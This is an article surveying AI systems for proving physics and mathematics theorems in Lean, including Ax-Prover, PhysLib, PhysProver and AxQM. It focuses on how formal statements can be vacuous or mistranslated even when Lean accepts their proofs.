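Language models wrote many of the statements in NuminaMath-LEAN, and some are wrong. In one, four different primes below 100 must each equal 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 or 9, and the conclusion is that their sum is 190. Only 2, 3, 5 and 7 meet these conditions, and they add up to 17.

The statement looks like a garbled version of a contest puzzle in which the digits 1 to 7 and 9, used once each, must form four two-digit primes. One solution is 29, 41, 53 and 67, which add up to 190. The translation applied the condition on the digits to the primes.

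Ax-Prover flagged the error at the start of its sketch, where it wrote that the sum had to be 17. The team then replaced the claim with its negation, which Ax-Prover proved. The sketch also wrongly described the premises as contradictory. They are consistent, since 2, 3, 5 and 7 satisfy them, and only the conclusion is false. If the premises had been contradictory, the theorem would have been vacuously true and Lean would have accepted a proof of it. A prover that looks only for complete proofs would then have counted the bad translation as a success.

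### A gap in a cryptography proof

In two case studies, researchers used Ax-Prover as an assistant. The first is about ciphers such as AES, which scramble data partly by multiplying it by a matrix. A good matrix spreads changes widely, so that altering one part of the input alters many parts of the output. Cryptographers measure this with the branch number

B(M) = min { w(x) + w(Mx) : x ≠ 0 }

where w(x) is the number of nonzero entries in the vector x. The identity matrix is the worst choice. It leaves (1, 0) unchanged, so its branch number is only 2. For an n × n matrix, the branch number can never exceed n + 1, since a vector with one nonzero entry produces at most n nonzero entries.

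Computing B(M) directly means trying every vector. Mishra, Kumar and colleagues had shown in 2024 that for an invertible matrix it is enough to try vectors with at most (n + 1)/2 nonzero entries, rounded down, with both M and its inverse. If y = Mx, then x = M⁻¹y, so M and M⁻¹ give the same total for the pair. The shorter search therefore finds every pair in which x or y is within this limit. If both exceed the limit, their total is more than n + 1 and can't be the minimum.

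A cryptography researcher on the team used Ax-Prover to check this theorem. An AI agent translated the statements into Lean, the researcher checked the translations, and Ax-Prover proved the statements one by one. Most steps took a few minutes. Two needed expert help, including the step about pairs in which both vectors have many nonzero entries. Ax-Prover could not prove that step until the researcher suggested splitting it into two cases. The finished proof was about 2,000 lines of Lean and took two working days on a laptop.

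The work exposed a gap in the original proof. At one point, Mishra and colleagues take the minimum over vectors x with many nonzero entries for which Mx has few. If M is the identity matrix, Mx equals x, so no such vector exists and the minimum is undefined. A mathematician might ignore the empty set, but Lean requires a rule for it. Mathlib's usual function for the minimum of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, and a branch number of 0 would be wrong. The Lean proof includes the conditions that prevent this.

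Breen and colleagues call the gap significant, but it is easy to repair, and the theorem was correct. The gap did not affect Mishra and colleagues' algorithm for computing branch numbers. The researcher gained a proof with every condition written out and some lemmas that other people could reuse.

### The meaning of "much less than 1"

The second case study comes from quantum key distribution, which lets two people create a shared secret key by exchanging quantum particles. In a security proof published in 1999, Hoi-Kwong Lo and Hoi Fung Chau assume that the two people share R pairs of particles, which ideally are perfectly entangled. They state in one lemma that if the real pairs are close to perfect, their state has low entropy, which limits what an eavesdropper can learn.

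The lemma measures closeness by fidelity, which is 1 for perfect pairs. If the fidelity is greater than 1 − δ, then the entropy S, in bits, satisfies

S < −(1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ) − δ log₂(δ / (4ᴿ − 1))

For one pair and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.097 bits, while a completely random pair has 2 bits.

Lo and Chau's brief proof uses the state's 4ᴿ eigenvalues, which add up to 1 and determine the entropy. High fidelity makes the largest eigenvalue greater than 1 − δ. The entropy is then highest when the other eigenvalues share the remaining δ equally, which gives the formula. Proving this last step in Lean required general results on how entropy rises as a distribution becomes more even. The team proved these as separate lemmas so that other projects can use them.

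The original lemma assumes that δ ≪ 1, meaning that δ is much less than 1. Physicists often use this notation, but it has no exact meaning that Lean could check. Still, the lemma needs some limit on δ. Suppose δ is 0.99 and there is one pair, in a completely random state. Its fidelity is 1/4, which is greater than 1 − δ = 0.01, so without a limit the lemma would apply. The upper bound on the pair's entropy would then be about 1.65 bits, but its actual entropy is 2 bits.

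The team replaced δ ≪ 1 by hand with the condition δ ≤ 1 − 1/(4ᴿ − 1). For one pair, this allows δ to be as large as 2/3. Finding where the formula's right-hand side stops increasing shows that it remains valid up to 3/4, so the chosen condition is safe and only slightly too strict. It also covers every value that Lo and Chau could reasonably have meant. The team could not have learned any of this from Lean. If they had picked a condition that only allowed δ below one in a billion, the proof would still have compiled, but it would have been useless for most real equipment.

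The lemma is one step in an argument about security. The argument also depends on the other steps and on the equipment producing pairs of the required quality. Anyone who wants to recheck the proofs in either case study has to ask Breen and colleagues for the Lean code.

### The simpler agent of 2026

Four months after Ax-Prover, a team at the same company presented AxProverBase, the simpler agent that Requena and colleagues tested on PutnamBench. It has no Orchestrator. The model gets at most one batch of searches per round, and Lean compiles every version of the proof, whereas in Ax-Prover the model chooses when to compile. The model also records lessons from earlier rounds, a kind of memory that Breen and colleagues had planned to give Ax-Prover.

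AxProverBase solved 54.7% of PutnamBench, compared with Ax-Prover's 14%. This shows that a system can do well without three separate agents, but not that the simpler design is better, because AxProverBase ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model than the Sonnet 4.5 that Ax-Prover used. AxProverBase could also search the web, where solutions to old Putnam problems are easy to find. Requena and colleagues allowed this because they think the main difficulty is writing Lean that compiles, and they wanted to know how useful the agent would be in practice.

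They found that compiler feedback helped more than memory or searching Mathlib, which answers the question that the comparison with plain Sonnet left open. For memory, notes worked better than a record of the last five attempts. With notes, the agent proved 7% more theorems on average at a 20% lower cost, and its results varied half as much from run to run.

Memory and search mostly reduced trivial mistakes. The full system made 53% fewer errors in theorem names and 26% fewer syntax errors than an agent with only compiler feedback. About as many attempts failed because part of the proof was still missing. The agent therefore spent a larger share of its rounds on the mathematics rather than on Lean.

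One published example shows how much work Lean can add. The task is to prove that if ab = −ba, then (a + b)² = a² + b². Physicists encounter this rule with the Pauli matrices, which describe spin. On paper, the square expands to a² + ab + ba + b², and the middle terms cancel. The agent found this argument immediately, but it then reasoned at length about how to move brackets so that ab and ba would be adjacent in the form Lean required, and its first attempt did not compile.

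On problems nearer to research, AxProverBase solved 98% of FATE-M and 66% of FATE-H, with one run per problem. It solved 24% of FATE-X, the hardest of the three algebra sets, and 59% of LeanCat, a set of category theory problems. The average cost across these sets and PutnamBench was $12.60 per problem, including failures. *Numina-Lean-Agent* takes the same general approach. It uses an ordinary coding agent with Lean tools and improves it by switching to a better model instead of training one.

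The agent's success depends heavily on which model it uses. Without feedback, the Claude and Gemini models that Requena and colleagues tested did about equally badly. As part of the agent, the Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the Gemini models. The main reason was that the Gemini models kept trying to load files from older versions of Lean and Mathlib, or files that had never existed, a problem Breen and colleagues had also found in specialised provers. This caused 56% of the failed attempts by Gemini 3 Flash and 33% of those by Gemini 3 Pro, but about 1% or less for the Claude models. The Gemini models made this mistake even though the instructions named the correct versions and the agent had search tools.

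## LeanPhysBench and PhysProver, college physics in Lean

Ax-Prover's quantum problems were mostly linear algebra, which Mathlib covers well. First-year physics also uses quantities with units, such as 3 meters or 5 newtons, and Mathlib supplies only the numbers. In *Lean4Physics*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) presented PhysLib, a library of units and physical laws, and LeanPhysBench, a benchmark of 200 problems that use PhysLib. They believe LeanPhysBench is the first physics benchmark in Lean.

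### Units as types

PhysLib extends a unit system that the mathematician Terence Tao wrote in Lean. Every quantity has a type that records its dimension, so `Length`, `Time` and `Force` are different types, and adding a length to a time is a type error.

A dimension is a list of exponents, one for each of the seven base units, which include the meter, the kilogram and the second. The exponents for length, mass and time are (1, 0, −2) for acceleration and (1, 1, −2) for force. Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, and dividing subtracts them. Mass times acceleration therefore has the exponents (0, 1, 0) + (1, 0, −2) = (1, 1, −2), which match those of force.

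Tracking dimensions makes some proofs longer. Lean doesn't automatically accept a charge divided by a voltage as a capacitance, even though the dimensions match. One LeanPhysBench problem therefore includes a hypothesis that the dimensions are equal and uses it to convert one type into the other. When both sides of an equation have the same type, the lemma `Scalar.val_inj` reduces the equation to one between real numbers, which Mathlib's tactics can handle.

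PhysLib also has derivatives, constants and laws, sorted into six topics from mechanics to modern physics, but it covers only mechanics in any detail. It is unrelated to Physlib, the larger library that grew out of PhysLean.

### From a question to a theorem

Li and colleagues adapted 104 college problems from a standard textbook and an existing question set, and 96 competition problems from an Olympiad practice book. They rated 62 of the competition problems as easy and 34 as hard. About half of the 200 problems are in mechanics.

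Each question first became a claim to prove, so "find the acceleration" turned into "prove that the acceleration is 6 m/s²". A language model wrote a solution to each problem, and the team used the physical laws and initial conditions from that solution as hypotheses. One expert then wrote the Lean statement, and at least two checked it.

In one college problem, an object's position in meters after t seconds is 3t² − 2t, and the task is to find its acceleration a and initial velocity v₀. A student would differentiate once to get the velocity, 6t − 2, and again to get the acceleration, 6. The Lean version works differently. Here it is with simpler names and without the units:

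```lean
theorem find_a_and_v₀ (a v₀ : ℝ) (x y : ℝ → ℝ)
    (law : ∀ t, x t = a * t ^ 2 / 2 + v₀ * t)
    (given : ∀ t, y t = 3 * t ^ 2 - 2 * t)
    (same : x = y) :
    a = 6 ∧ v₀ = -2
```

The hypothesis `law` is the usual formula for motion with constant acceleration, `given` is the formula from the problem, and `same` equates the two. This means that for every t

at²/2 + v₀t = 3t² − 2t

Setting t = 1 gives a/2 + v₀ = 1, and setting t = 2 gives 2a + 2v₀ = 8, so a = 6 and v₀ = −2. The proof takes the law of motion as given and involves no derivatives. The full statement has six more hypotheses, none of which the proof needs.

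Assuming a law is reasonable, since mathematics alone can't establish how objects move. But a statement can also assume most of the solution. Another college problem involves two masses, and its formulas fit a block on a frictionless table that a hanging weight pulls by a string. The physics consists of applying Newton's second law to each mass:

T = m₁a and m₂g − T = m₂a

Adding these gives a = m₂g/(m₁ + m₂), and the tension T follows. The Lean statement includes neither equation. It assumes the final formulas for a and T, and the goal is to prove the formula for a, slightly rearranged, and the formula for T, unchanged. The second part is therefore vacuous, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proved it by citing the hypothesis.

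The same thing happens in a hard competition problem about a rope wound around a post. Friction makes the tension grow with the angle θ according to dT/dθ = μT, where μ is the coefficient of friction. Integrating gives log(T(θ)/T(0)) = μθ, so a small mass m can balance a large mass M if the rope makes log(M/m)/(2πμ) turns. The Lean statement includes both the differential equation and the integrated result as hypotheses. The published proof uses only the integrated result, so it requires just substitution and rearrangement.

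### Wrong numbers with the right units

Two of the problems that Li and colleagues print appear to have wrong answers, even though Lean accepted their proofs.

One asks for the electric force on a charge of 5 nanocoulombs from two others, 1 nanocoulomb at a distance of 2 cm and −3 nanocoulombs at 4 cm. Coulomb's law gives

9 × 10⁹ × 5 × 10⁻⁹ × (10⁻⁹/0.02² − 3 × 10⁻⁹/0.04²) ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ newtons

The printed theorem gives the force as 2.8 × 10⁻²³ newtons, which is too small by a factor of 10¹⁸. Entering Coulomb's constant as 9 × 10⁻⁹ instead of 9 × 10⁹ would produce this error.

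The other problem is about a gas that expands as its pressure and temperature fall. It asks for the cube root of the ratio of the volumes, which is how many times wider a spherical balloon would become. The Lean statement converts the starting temperature of 15 degrees to kelvins as 1.8 × 15 + 273.15. Converting from Celsius only requires adding 273.15; the factor of 1.8 is for converting between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If the original temperatures were in Celsius, the balloon should become 4.52 times as wide, but the theorem implies 4.21. Both Gemini and the specialised prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved the theorem.

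PhysLib's types could not have caught either mistake, because a force with the wrong value still has the right type. The expert reviewers missed them too. Comparing the answers with the textbook's, or estimating their size, would have been a better test.

### The 2025 scores

Li and colleagues gave eight models 16 attempts at each problem. Each prompt contained the problem in both words and Lean. In half of the runs, the prompt also contained the text of PhysLib.

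| Model | With PhysLib | Without | Hard problems, with PhysLib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5% | 7.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 14.5% | 11.5% | 5.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 13.0% | 10.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 12.5% | 9.0% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0% |

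The published table swaps Qwen3-8B's two overall scores, as its scores on the separate parts show. With the swap corrected, PhysLib raised the average score by 11.75 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the three closed general models, Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o. The three specialised provers gained only about 3 points each.

Models without PhysLib in the prompt had to prove statements about definitions they had probably never seen, so their low scores are unsurprising. The comparison mainly shows how well each model can learn an unfamiliar library by reading it. General models were much better at this, although the specialised provers did better without the library.

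A problem about a crate shows how little physics some of the proofs require. A pull of 230 newtons starts the 500-newton crate moving, and 200 newtons keeps it moving. The natural-language version includes a complete solution, and the Lean hypotheses define each coefficient of friction as one force divided by another. That leaves only 230/500 = 0.46 and 200/500 = 0.40 to prove. Even so, only one of the eight models, Goedel-Prover, solved it. Its proof had to extract the numbers from their units and convert between real and rational numbers, because the statement declares the coefficients as rational.

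Li and colleagues suggest that specialised provers did better on the hard problems because they are better at long deductions. The evidence is thin, since these provers solved only one to three of the 34 problems. The scores also vary between versions of the paper. The abstract gives Claude 35% and DeepSeek-Prover 16%, which matches the version of *Lean4Physics* submitted for review. In that version, Gemini solved two of the hard problems and each specialised prover solved four. In the conference version, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report an average benefit of 11.90 points from PhysLib.

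All eight models are now old, and newer general models have solved every problem in Vals AI's ProofBench. Current models would probably do far better on LeanPhysBench than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, because so many of the benchmark's problems reduce to algebra once a model can use the library.

### Training a prover on physics

In *PhysProver*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a specialised prover by training it on physics. They took lemmas from PhysLean, whose subjects range from classical mechanics to string theory, and kept 2,933 for training and 250 for testing. Each came with the definitions and lemmas that precede it in the library.

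To get more training problems, the PhysProver team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write ten new conjectures based on each training lemma. Of the 29,330 conjectures, 6,971 were valid Lean. Three specialised provers then made 16 attempts at each, and the team kept the 2,608 that were proved at least once. This brought the training set, PhysLeanData, to 5,541 statements. The filter removes false conjectures, but also true ones that are too hard for existing provers.

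The team started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and used reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of proofs of the same statement, and Lean's verdict gives each one a reward r of 1 or 0. The training then uses each proof's advantage over the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If two proofs in a group of eight succeed, for example, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each successful proof has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed one −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to write proofs like the successful ones. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is no difference in reward to learn from. Proofs containing `sorry`, `admit` or `apply?` get no reward even if they compile. Training started with statements that have short known proofs and took about eight hours on eight GPUs.

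The resulting model, PhysProver, solved 36.4% of the test lemmas with 16 attempts each, compared with 34.0% for the original. The percentages for each field correspond to these numbers of lemmas:

| Field | Lemmas | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | PhysProver | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical physics | 51 | 28 | 30 | 27 |
| Particles and strings | 67 | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Relativity | 61 | 23 | 24 | 18 |
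| Quantum field theory | 71 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| **All** | **250** | **85** | **91** | **86** |

The gain was six lemmas, one or two in each field. GPT-5 solved 66. PhysProver beat both general models overall, but Claude was well ahead in quantum field theory, where the lemmas come with more text.

One of the new successes concerns the time contraction of two quantum fields, the difference between two standard ways of ordering their product. The lemma states that applying one of these orderings, normal ordering, to the contraction gives zero. The original model began correctly but cited two lemmas that don't exist, while PhysProver used lemmas from the text it had been given. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training improved the model's use of such context. However, the test may favor PhysProver because the team split the lemmas at random, so closely related lemmas from the same part of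 PhysLean could have appeared in both training and testing.

PhysProver also solved 170 of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, while the original model solved 167. Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence that physics training helps with mathematics. But the net gain is only three problems, and PhysProver did slightly worse on one set of competition problems.

Training the model to imitate the correct proofs in PhysLeanData, many of them written by people, lowered its score from 34.0% to 27.6%. Training it to imitate its own successful proofs instead raised the score to 35.6%. Zhang and colleagues think the proofs in PhysLeanData were too unlike what the model would normally write for it to learn from them.

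### A similar gain from search

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, got a similar improvement without training. One model suggests possible next steps in words, rates each suggestion, and writes complete Lean proofs that follow the plan so far. A suggestion's reward is its rating plus the share of its proofs that compile. The search favors steps that have earned high rewards or that it has rarely tried. The system never gives the model Lean's error messages.

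The table compares this search with ordinary sampling, allowing each method 16 proof attempts per problem. Each score is an average over five runs, and the LeanPhysBench runs included PhysLib in the prompt.

| Model | PhysLeanData, sampling | PhysLeanData, search | LeanPhysBench, sampling | LeanPhysBench, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover | 25.2% | 27.5% | 13.5% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 33.8% | 36.2% | 14.5% | 16.5% |
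| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 31.9% | 33.8% | 15.0% | 16.5% |

The gains are small, three or four problems on LeanPhysBench, but larger than the usual variation between runs. For DeepSeek-Prover, search added 2.4 points on PhysLeanData, as much as PhysProver's training did. Including PhysLib in the prompt helped more than search did. Without PhysLib, search reached only 11.5% to 13.0% on LeanPhysBench, less than each model scored by sampling with the library.

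Vamshi and Yang also checked which axioms each successful proof used and found that none of the physics proofs depended on a hidden `sorry`. This check rules out one kind of false success, but a proof about a wrongly converted temperature would still pass it.

### Writing the statement

All these tests give the model a finished Lean statement. In FormalPhysics, a benchmark from *FormalScience* (Meadows, Zhang and Freitas, 2026), the model has to write the statement itself. It has 200 university-level problems, mainly in quantum mechanics and electromagnetism, each with a solution in words and a Lean version with a full proof.

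A physicist built the set in about a month for $50, with help from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models turned bare derivations into questions with worked answers, then wrote Lean code and corrected it until it compiled. The physicist then asked the model how well the code matched the answer in words, and decided whether the match was good enough. If not, the model revised the code, for up to three rounds.

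All 200 Lean versions compile. To estimate how many are faithful, Meadows and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to check whether each one preserved the logic of the original problem. Of the 200, 72% passed, the lowest share among the seven datasets they compared. The share for MiniF2F was 92%.

They used the same judge on statements that other systems wrote for these problems.

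| System | Statements that compile | Statements whose logic the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, one attempt | 14.5% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.1, one revision after errors | 17.0% | 82.0% |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B | 51.5% | 10.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B as an agent | 31.0% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-14B variant as an agent | 52.0% | 10.5% |

GPT-5.1 usually kept the meaning but wrote code that did not compile, while Kimina's code compiled about half the time but rarely kept the meaning. Meadows and colleagues call this a trade-off, but they found almost no correlation between the two qualities among systems without agents, so a system that is better at one isn't necessarily worse at the other. A user needs a statement that both compiles and keeps the meaning. The two percentages don't show how often that happened, but it could have happened in at most 14.5% of GPT-5.1's first attempts.

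The judge's verdicts are also uncertain. GPT-4.1 mini accepted the logic of 76.5% of GPT-5.1's first attempts, while a second, smaller judge, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, accepted 28%. Agreement between the two judges was between 0.28 and 0.37, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means perfect agreement. Both ranked GPT-5.1 first on every measure, so they may be useful for comparing systems, but they can't establish what share of the statements is faithful.

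### What went wrong in FormalPhysics

Meadows and colleagues also found that in about a quarter of the problems, the Lean version replaces the original physics calculation with an abstract claim. One problem is to find the potential energy of a charge q at distance r, which requires integrating the electric force along a path from infinity. The Lean theorem is only that q(φ(r) − 0) = qφ(r), where φ is the potential. This equation is true for any function φ and any number q.

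Another problem derives Gauss's law for gravity, which relates the gravitational field passing through a closed surface to the mass inside. The derivation starts from Poisson's equation, ∇²φ = 4πGρ, integrates both sides over a volume, and uses the divergence theorem to turn one integral into an integral over the surface. This is the Lean version, lightly reformatted:

```lean
theorem C5_gauss_from_poisson (G S V1 V2 : ℝ)
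    (hPoisson : V1 = (4 * π * G) * V2)
    (hDivThm : S = V1) :
    S = (4 * π * G) * V2 := by
  simpa [hPoisson] using hDivThm
```

S, V1 and V2 are just real numbers, although the names of the hypotheses suggest physics. Lean has checked that if S equals V1, and V1 equals a multiple of V2, then S equals the same multiple of V2. The statement contains no field, surface or volume, and the divergence theorem appears only as the assumption that two numbers are equal.

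More than three quarters of the quantum mechanics problems replace the original objects with simpler ones. For example, one is about the number operator of a quantum oscillator, which counts its units of energy. It is built from position q and momentum p:

N = ½(q − ip)(q + ip) = ½(q² + p² + i(qp − pq))

In quantum mechanics, q and p are operators whose order matters. In suitable units qp − pq = i, so the last term contributes −½ and N = ½(q² + p²) − ½. That ½ is the oscillator's zero-point energy, which it has even in its lowest state. The Lean version declares q and p as complex numbers, so qp = pq, and the last term and the zero-point energy both vanish. The formula in the theorem still looks right, so a reader has to check the types of q and p to notice the change.

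Some of the differences are harmless. About a third of the problems reach the original conclusion in a different way. About a quarter state assumptions that the text left out, such as a nonzero denominator, which can make the Lean version more precise than the original. But only 2% differ from the original only in this way.

Meadows and colleagues blame Lean's lack of direct support for vector calculus and quantum mechanics notation. That can't be the whole explanation, because Mathlib has the inner product spaces used to represent quantum states. Their own version of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle uses such a space, although it assumes the relation between position and momentum as a hypothesis.

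## AxQM and other benchmarks in quantum theory

In September 2026, a team affiliated with Axiomatic AI, the company behind Ax-Prover, released AxQM, a benchmark of 1,019 proof-synthesis tasks in quantum theory. All of them come from one textbook, Nielsen and Chuang's *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information*, which was also the source of Ax-Prover's QuantumTheorems. AxQM has about four times as many tasks as any earlier proof-synthesis benchmark in physics, but its usefulness also depends on whether its statements are faithful to the physics. The problems in FormalPhysics all compiled too, yet many had lost their physical content when translated into Lean.

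### From 687 items to 1,019 tasks

The team extracted 687 items from the book and formalized 505 of them with help from AI agents. The 182 they left out are essay questions, graphs to plot, numerical calculations, intuitive arguments, research problems and statements about infinite-dimensional systems.

Another 26 items have a Lean version but no task. Some are already theorems in Mathlib, some duplicate other items, some are definitions with nothing to prove, and the team removed some for poor quality. For the rest, Lean needs the item's proof to compile another task's statement. A quantum state, for instance, might be a structure that includes a proof that its length is 1, just as a `Particle` included a proof that its mass was positive. Nobody can state a theorem about a particular state until that proof exists, so the proof can't be left as a task.

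That leaves 479 items, averaging just over two tasks each. Many are easy, but the team kept them so that a model's score would measure how well it could complete a course based on the book.

AxQM's library assumes the postulates of quantum mechanics, and Lean checks only what follows from them. The team compares this with BCS theory, the standard theory of superconductivity, which assumes that electrons in a metal attract each other slightly and is limited to a simple family of states. From these two physical assumptions, mathematicians can rigorously derive the temperature at which the metal becomes superconducting. A Lean version would have to include both assumptions as hypotheses.

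### Finite dimensions and several registers

The library covers only systems with finitely many basis states. This suits quantum computing, because n qubits have 2ⁿ basis states and every operation on them is a matrix. The restriction excludes position and momentum, which satisfy qp − pq = i in suitable units, because no d × d matrices can satisfy this equation. The trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the same for qp and pq, so the left side has trace 0, while the right side has trace i·d. One FormalPhysics problem avoided this difficulty by declaring q and p as complex numbers, which removed the oscillator's zero-point energy. AxQM leaves such problems out, so it covers less but doesn't misstate them.

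Quantum algorithms usually involve several registers, or groups of qubits, and the combined system is described by a tensor product. To find the inner product of two combined states, one multiplies the inner products for the separate registers:

⟨a ⊗ b, c ⊗ d⟩ = ⟨a, c⟩ · ⟨b, d⟩

In a complex inner product ⟨a, c⟩, multiplying c by i multiplies the result by i, but multiplying a by i multiplies it by −i. Mathlib had a general type for functions that are linear in each of many arguments, but none that also allowed this change of sign. In December 2025, Lean forum user Paradoxy (2025) asked about the gap, hoping to build tensor products of families of quantum state spaces. Eric Wieser replied that filling it sounded "rather painful". The AxQM team extended its own copy of Mathlib to handle several registers. The benchmark runs on that copy, so a prover built for the standard library may need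 to look up unfamiliar definitions.

### Rules for grading

The team has a proof of every task, so none is impossible as written, unlike some tasks in miniF2F. It keeps the proofs private so that they don't end up in training data. Lean checks that each submission compiles, adds no axioms, and doesn't contain `sorry` or depend on anything that does.

A prover can attempt each task in isolation or work through its prerequisites first, using a published list of dependencies. The second way is closer to how a student uses a textbook. A prover that attempts a late theorem in isolation may have to rediscover several earlier ones, so scores from the two versions of the test aren't directly comparable.

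Nobody appears to have published a model's score on AxQM by early December 2026.

### Three theorems that prove too little

The grading rules can't detect a vacuous statement. The AxQM team describes three examples from outside its benchmark, each of which Lean would accept.

One concerns the distance that an object travels. For an object with starting velocity v₀ and constant acceleration a, a textbook would integrate the velocity, v₀ + at, to get v₀t + ½at². In Lean, someone could put the answer into the definition instead, roughly like this:

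```lean
noncomputable def distanceTravelled (v₀ a t : ℝ) : ℝ :=
  v₀ * t + a * t ^ 2 / 2

theorem distance_formula (v₀ a t : ℝ) :
    distanceTravelled v₀ a t = v₀ * t + a * t ^ 2 / 2 := rfl
```

The proof is `rfl`, which works because the two sides are the same by definition. Nothing in the file connects distance with velocity. The definition is also wrong in general. If v₀ is −2 and a is 6, the formula gives 0 after two thirds of a second, but by then the object has moved a third of a meter backwards and a third forwards. Defining distance as the integral of speed would have exposed the mistake, because the theorem would have been false.

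The other two examples come from Lean-QuantumAlg-Bench, a set of tasks that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues published in July 2026 in *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information*. In one, the statement bounds a quantity by a constant C times some expression but lets C depend on the variable.

Quantum simulation provides a simple illustration of why this matters. To simulate a system whose energy is the sum of two parts, X and Z, a quantum computer can apply the two parts one after the other for a short time t. If X and Z are the Pauli matrices of those names, the error is about t² when t is small. Now consider the false claim that the error is at most Ct³. At t = 0.1, C would have to be about 10, and at t = 0.01 about 100, so no single constant works. The order of two symbols decides whether Lean can tell:

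| Formal statement | Meaning | Provable? |
|---|---|---|
| `∃ C, ∀ t, error t ≤ C * t ^ 3` | One constant works for every t | No |
| `∀ t, ∃ C, error t ≤ C * t ^ 3` | Each t has its own constant | Yes |

Choosing C to be the error divided by t³ proves the second statement for a positive t. The same proof works with t¹⁰⁰ in place of t³, so the theorem doesn't establish anything about how the error shrinks.

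The remaining example is about phase estimation, a central step in Shor's algorithm for factoring numbers. A unitary operation U multiplies each of its eigenvectors u by a factor e^(2πiθ), and the circuit's job is to write the phase θ into a separate register. For eigenvectors whose phases fit exactly into the register, it does this:

|0⟩|uⱼ⟩ → |θⱼ⟩|uⱼ⟩

The task asks what happens to a combination of such eigenvectors, and the answer is

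|0⟩ Σ cⱼ|uⱼ⟩ → Σ cⱼ|θⱼ⟩|uⱼ⟩

A proof that a circuit does this would normally follow the state through the gates, including the controlled uses of U and the inverse Fourier transform. The Lean version instead assumes the circuit's effect on each eigenvector, and the conclusion follows immediately from the linearity of quantum operations. The same proof would work for any linear operation with the assumed effect, so it doesn't need a circuit.

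The step from single eigenvectors to combinations is a legitimate exercise, and its assumption is true of the real circuit, but someone could mistake the result for a check of phase estimation itself. The task has a difficulty rating of 7 out of 10 in the benchmark, and the task with the trivial bound has a 9, which suggests that the ratings reflect the intended theorems more than the ones in Lean.

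### How agents did on the rival benchmarks

Lean-QuantumAlg-Bench has 36 tasks on quantum algorithms. Its companion, Lean-QIT-Bench, has 40 on quantum information theory, which deals with noise, entropy and entanglement. In each task, the agent receives definitions and a formal statement and may edit only the proof. It gets one 30-minute attempt, during which it can run Lean any number of times but can't use the internet.

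Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested four models with and without a reference library of proved results. The table shows how many tasks each model completed.

| Model | Algorithms, without library (of 36) | With library | Information, without library (of 40) | With library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 25 | 21 | 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 18 | 11 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 15 | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| MiniMax M3 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 6 |

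The official scores weight each task by its difficulty. With the library, GPT-5.5 scored 60.4 out of 100 on algorithms and 59.6 on information theory. Its results varied greatly by subject. It completed only two of the 12 tasks on entropy and entanglement and three of the ten on simulation and related methods, and the library didn't raise either number. The models tested date from mid-2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

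The library helped every model on both sets, but the team ran each combination only once, and the runs with and without the library weren't fully matched. The team also didn't measure how closely the library's theorems resemble the tasks, so some of the gain could come from models finding a result that nearly solves the problem.

The models differed more in cost than in score. On the algorithm tasks with the library, the published figures work out to about $2 and eight minutes per task for GPT-5.5, compared with 4 cents and 21 minutes for DeepSeek.

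The two tasks that the AxQM team criticized account for 16 of the 265 difficulty points in Lean-QuantumAlg-Bench. A model that proved both would gain 6 points out of 100 without showing much about quantum algorithms. That is larger than some of the differences between conditions, such as the gain of less than 3 points that Kimi got from the library, but it isn't enough to overturn the main results.

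Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared only selected statements with their sources, and they acknowledge that errors may remain in the rest. They also document two limitations of their work.

The first is in a task about combining several unitary operations, each with its own label. A register of two qubits has four possible labels. If there are only three operations, the Lean version maps the unused label to zero, so the combined operation loses information and can't be unitary. But the theorem also assumes that it is unitary, so the hypotheses contradict each other, and the theorem is true only because no such circuit exists. With four operations there is no contradiction. The problem's wording covers only cases where every label is in use, so the Lean statement is faithful to it, but a user can't learn anything by applying the theorem to three operations.

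The second is in a task about entanglement concentration, which turns many weakly entangled pairs of particles into fewer perfectly entangled ones. If a pair's two possible results have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, its entanglement entropy is 0.47 bits, so 1,000 pairs can supply about 470 perfect ones. In the original theorem, two people in separate laboratories operate only on their own particles and communicate by ordinary means. The Lean version allows a broader class called separable operations, some of which the two people could never carry out in a finite number of rounds of communication. This makes the theorem easier to prove, because the operation shown to work need not be one they could carry out. The same change would make an impossibility theorem harder to prove, because the proof would have to rule out the whole broader class.

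### A circuit that has to exist

In October 2026, some of the same researchers released a new version of their quantum algorithm library that would reject a shortcut like the one in the phase-estimation task. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) does not mention AxQM's criticism, and no correction of the two tasks seems to have appeared.

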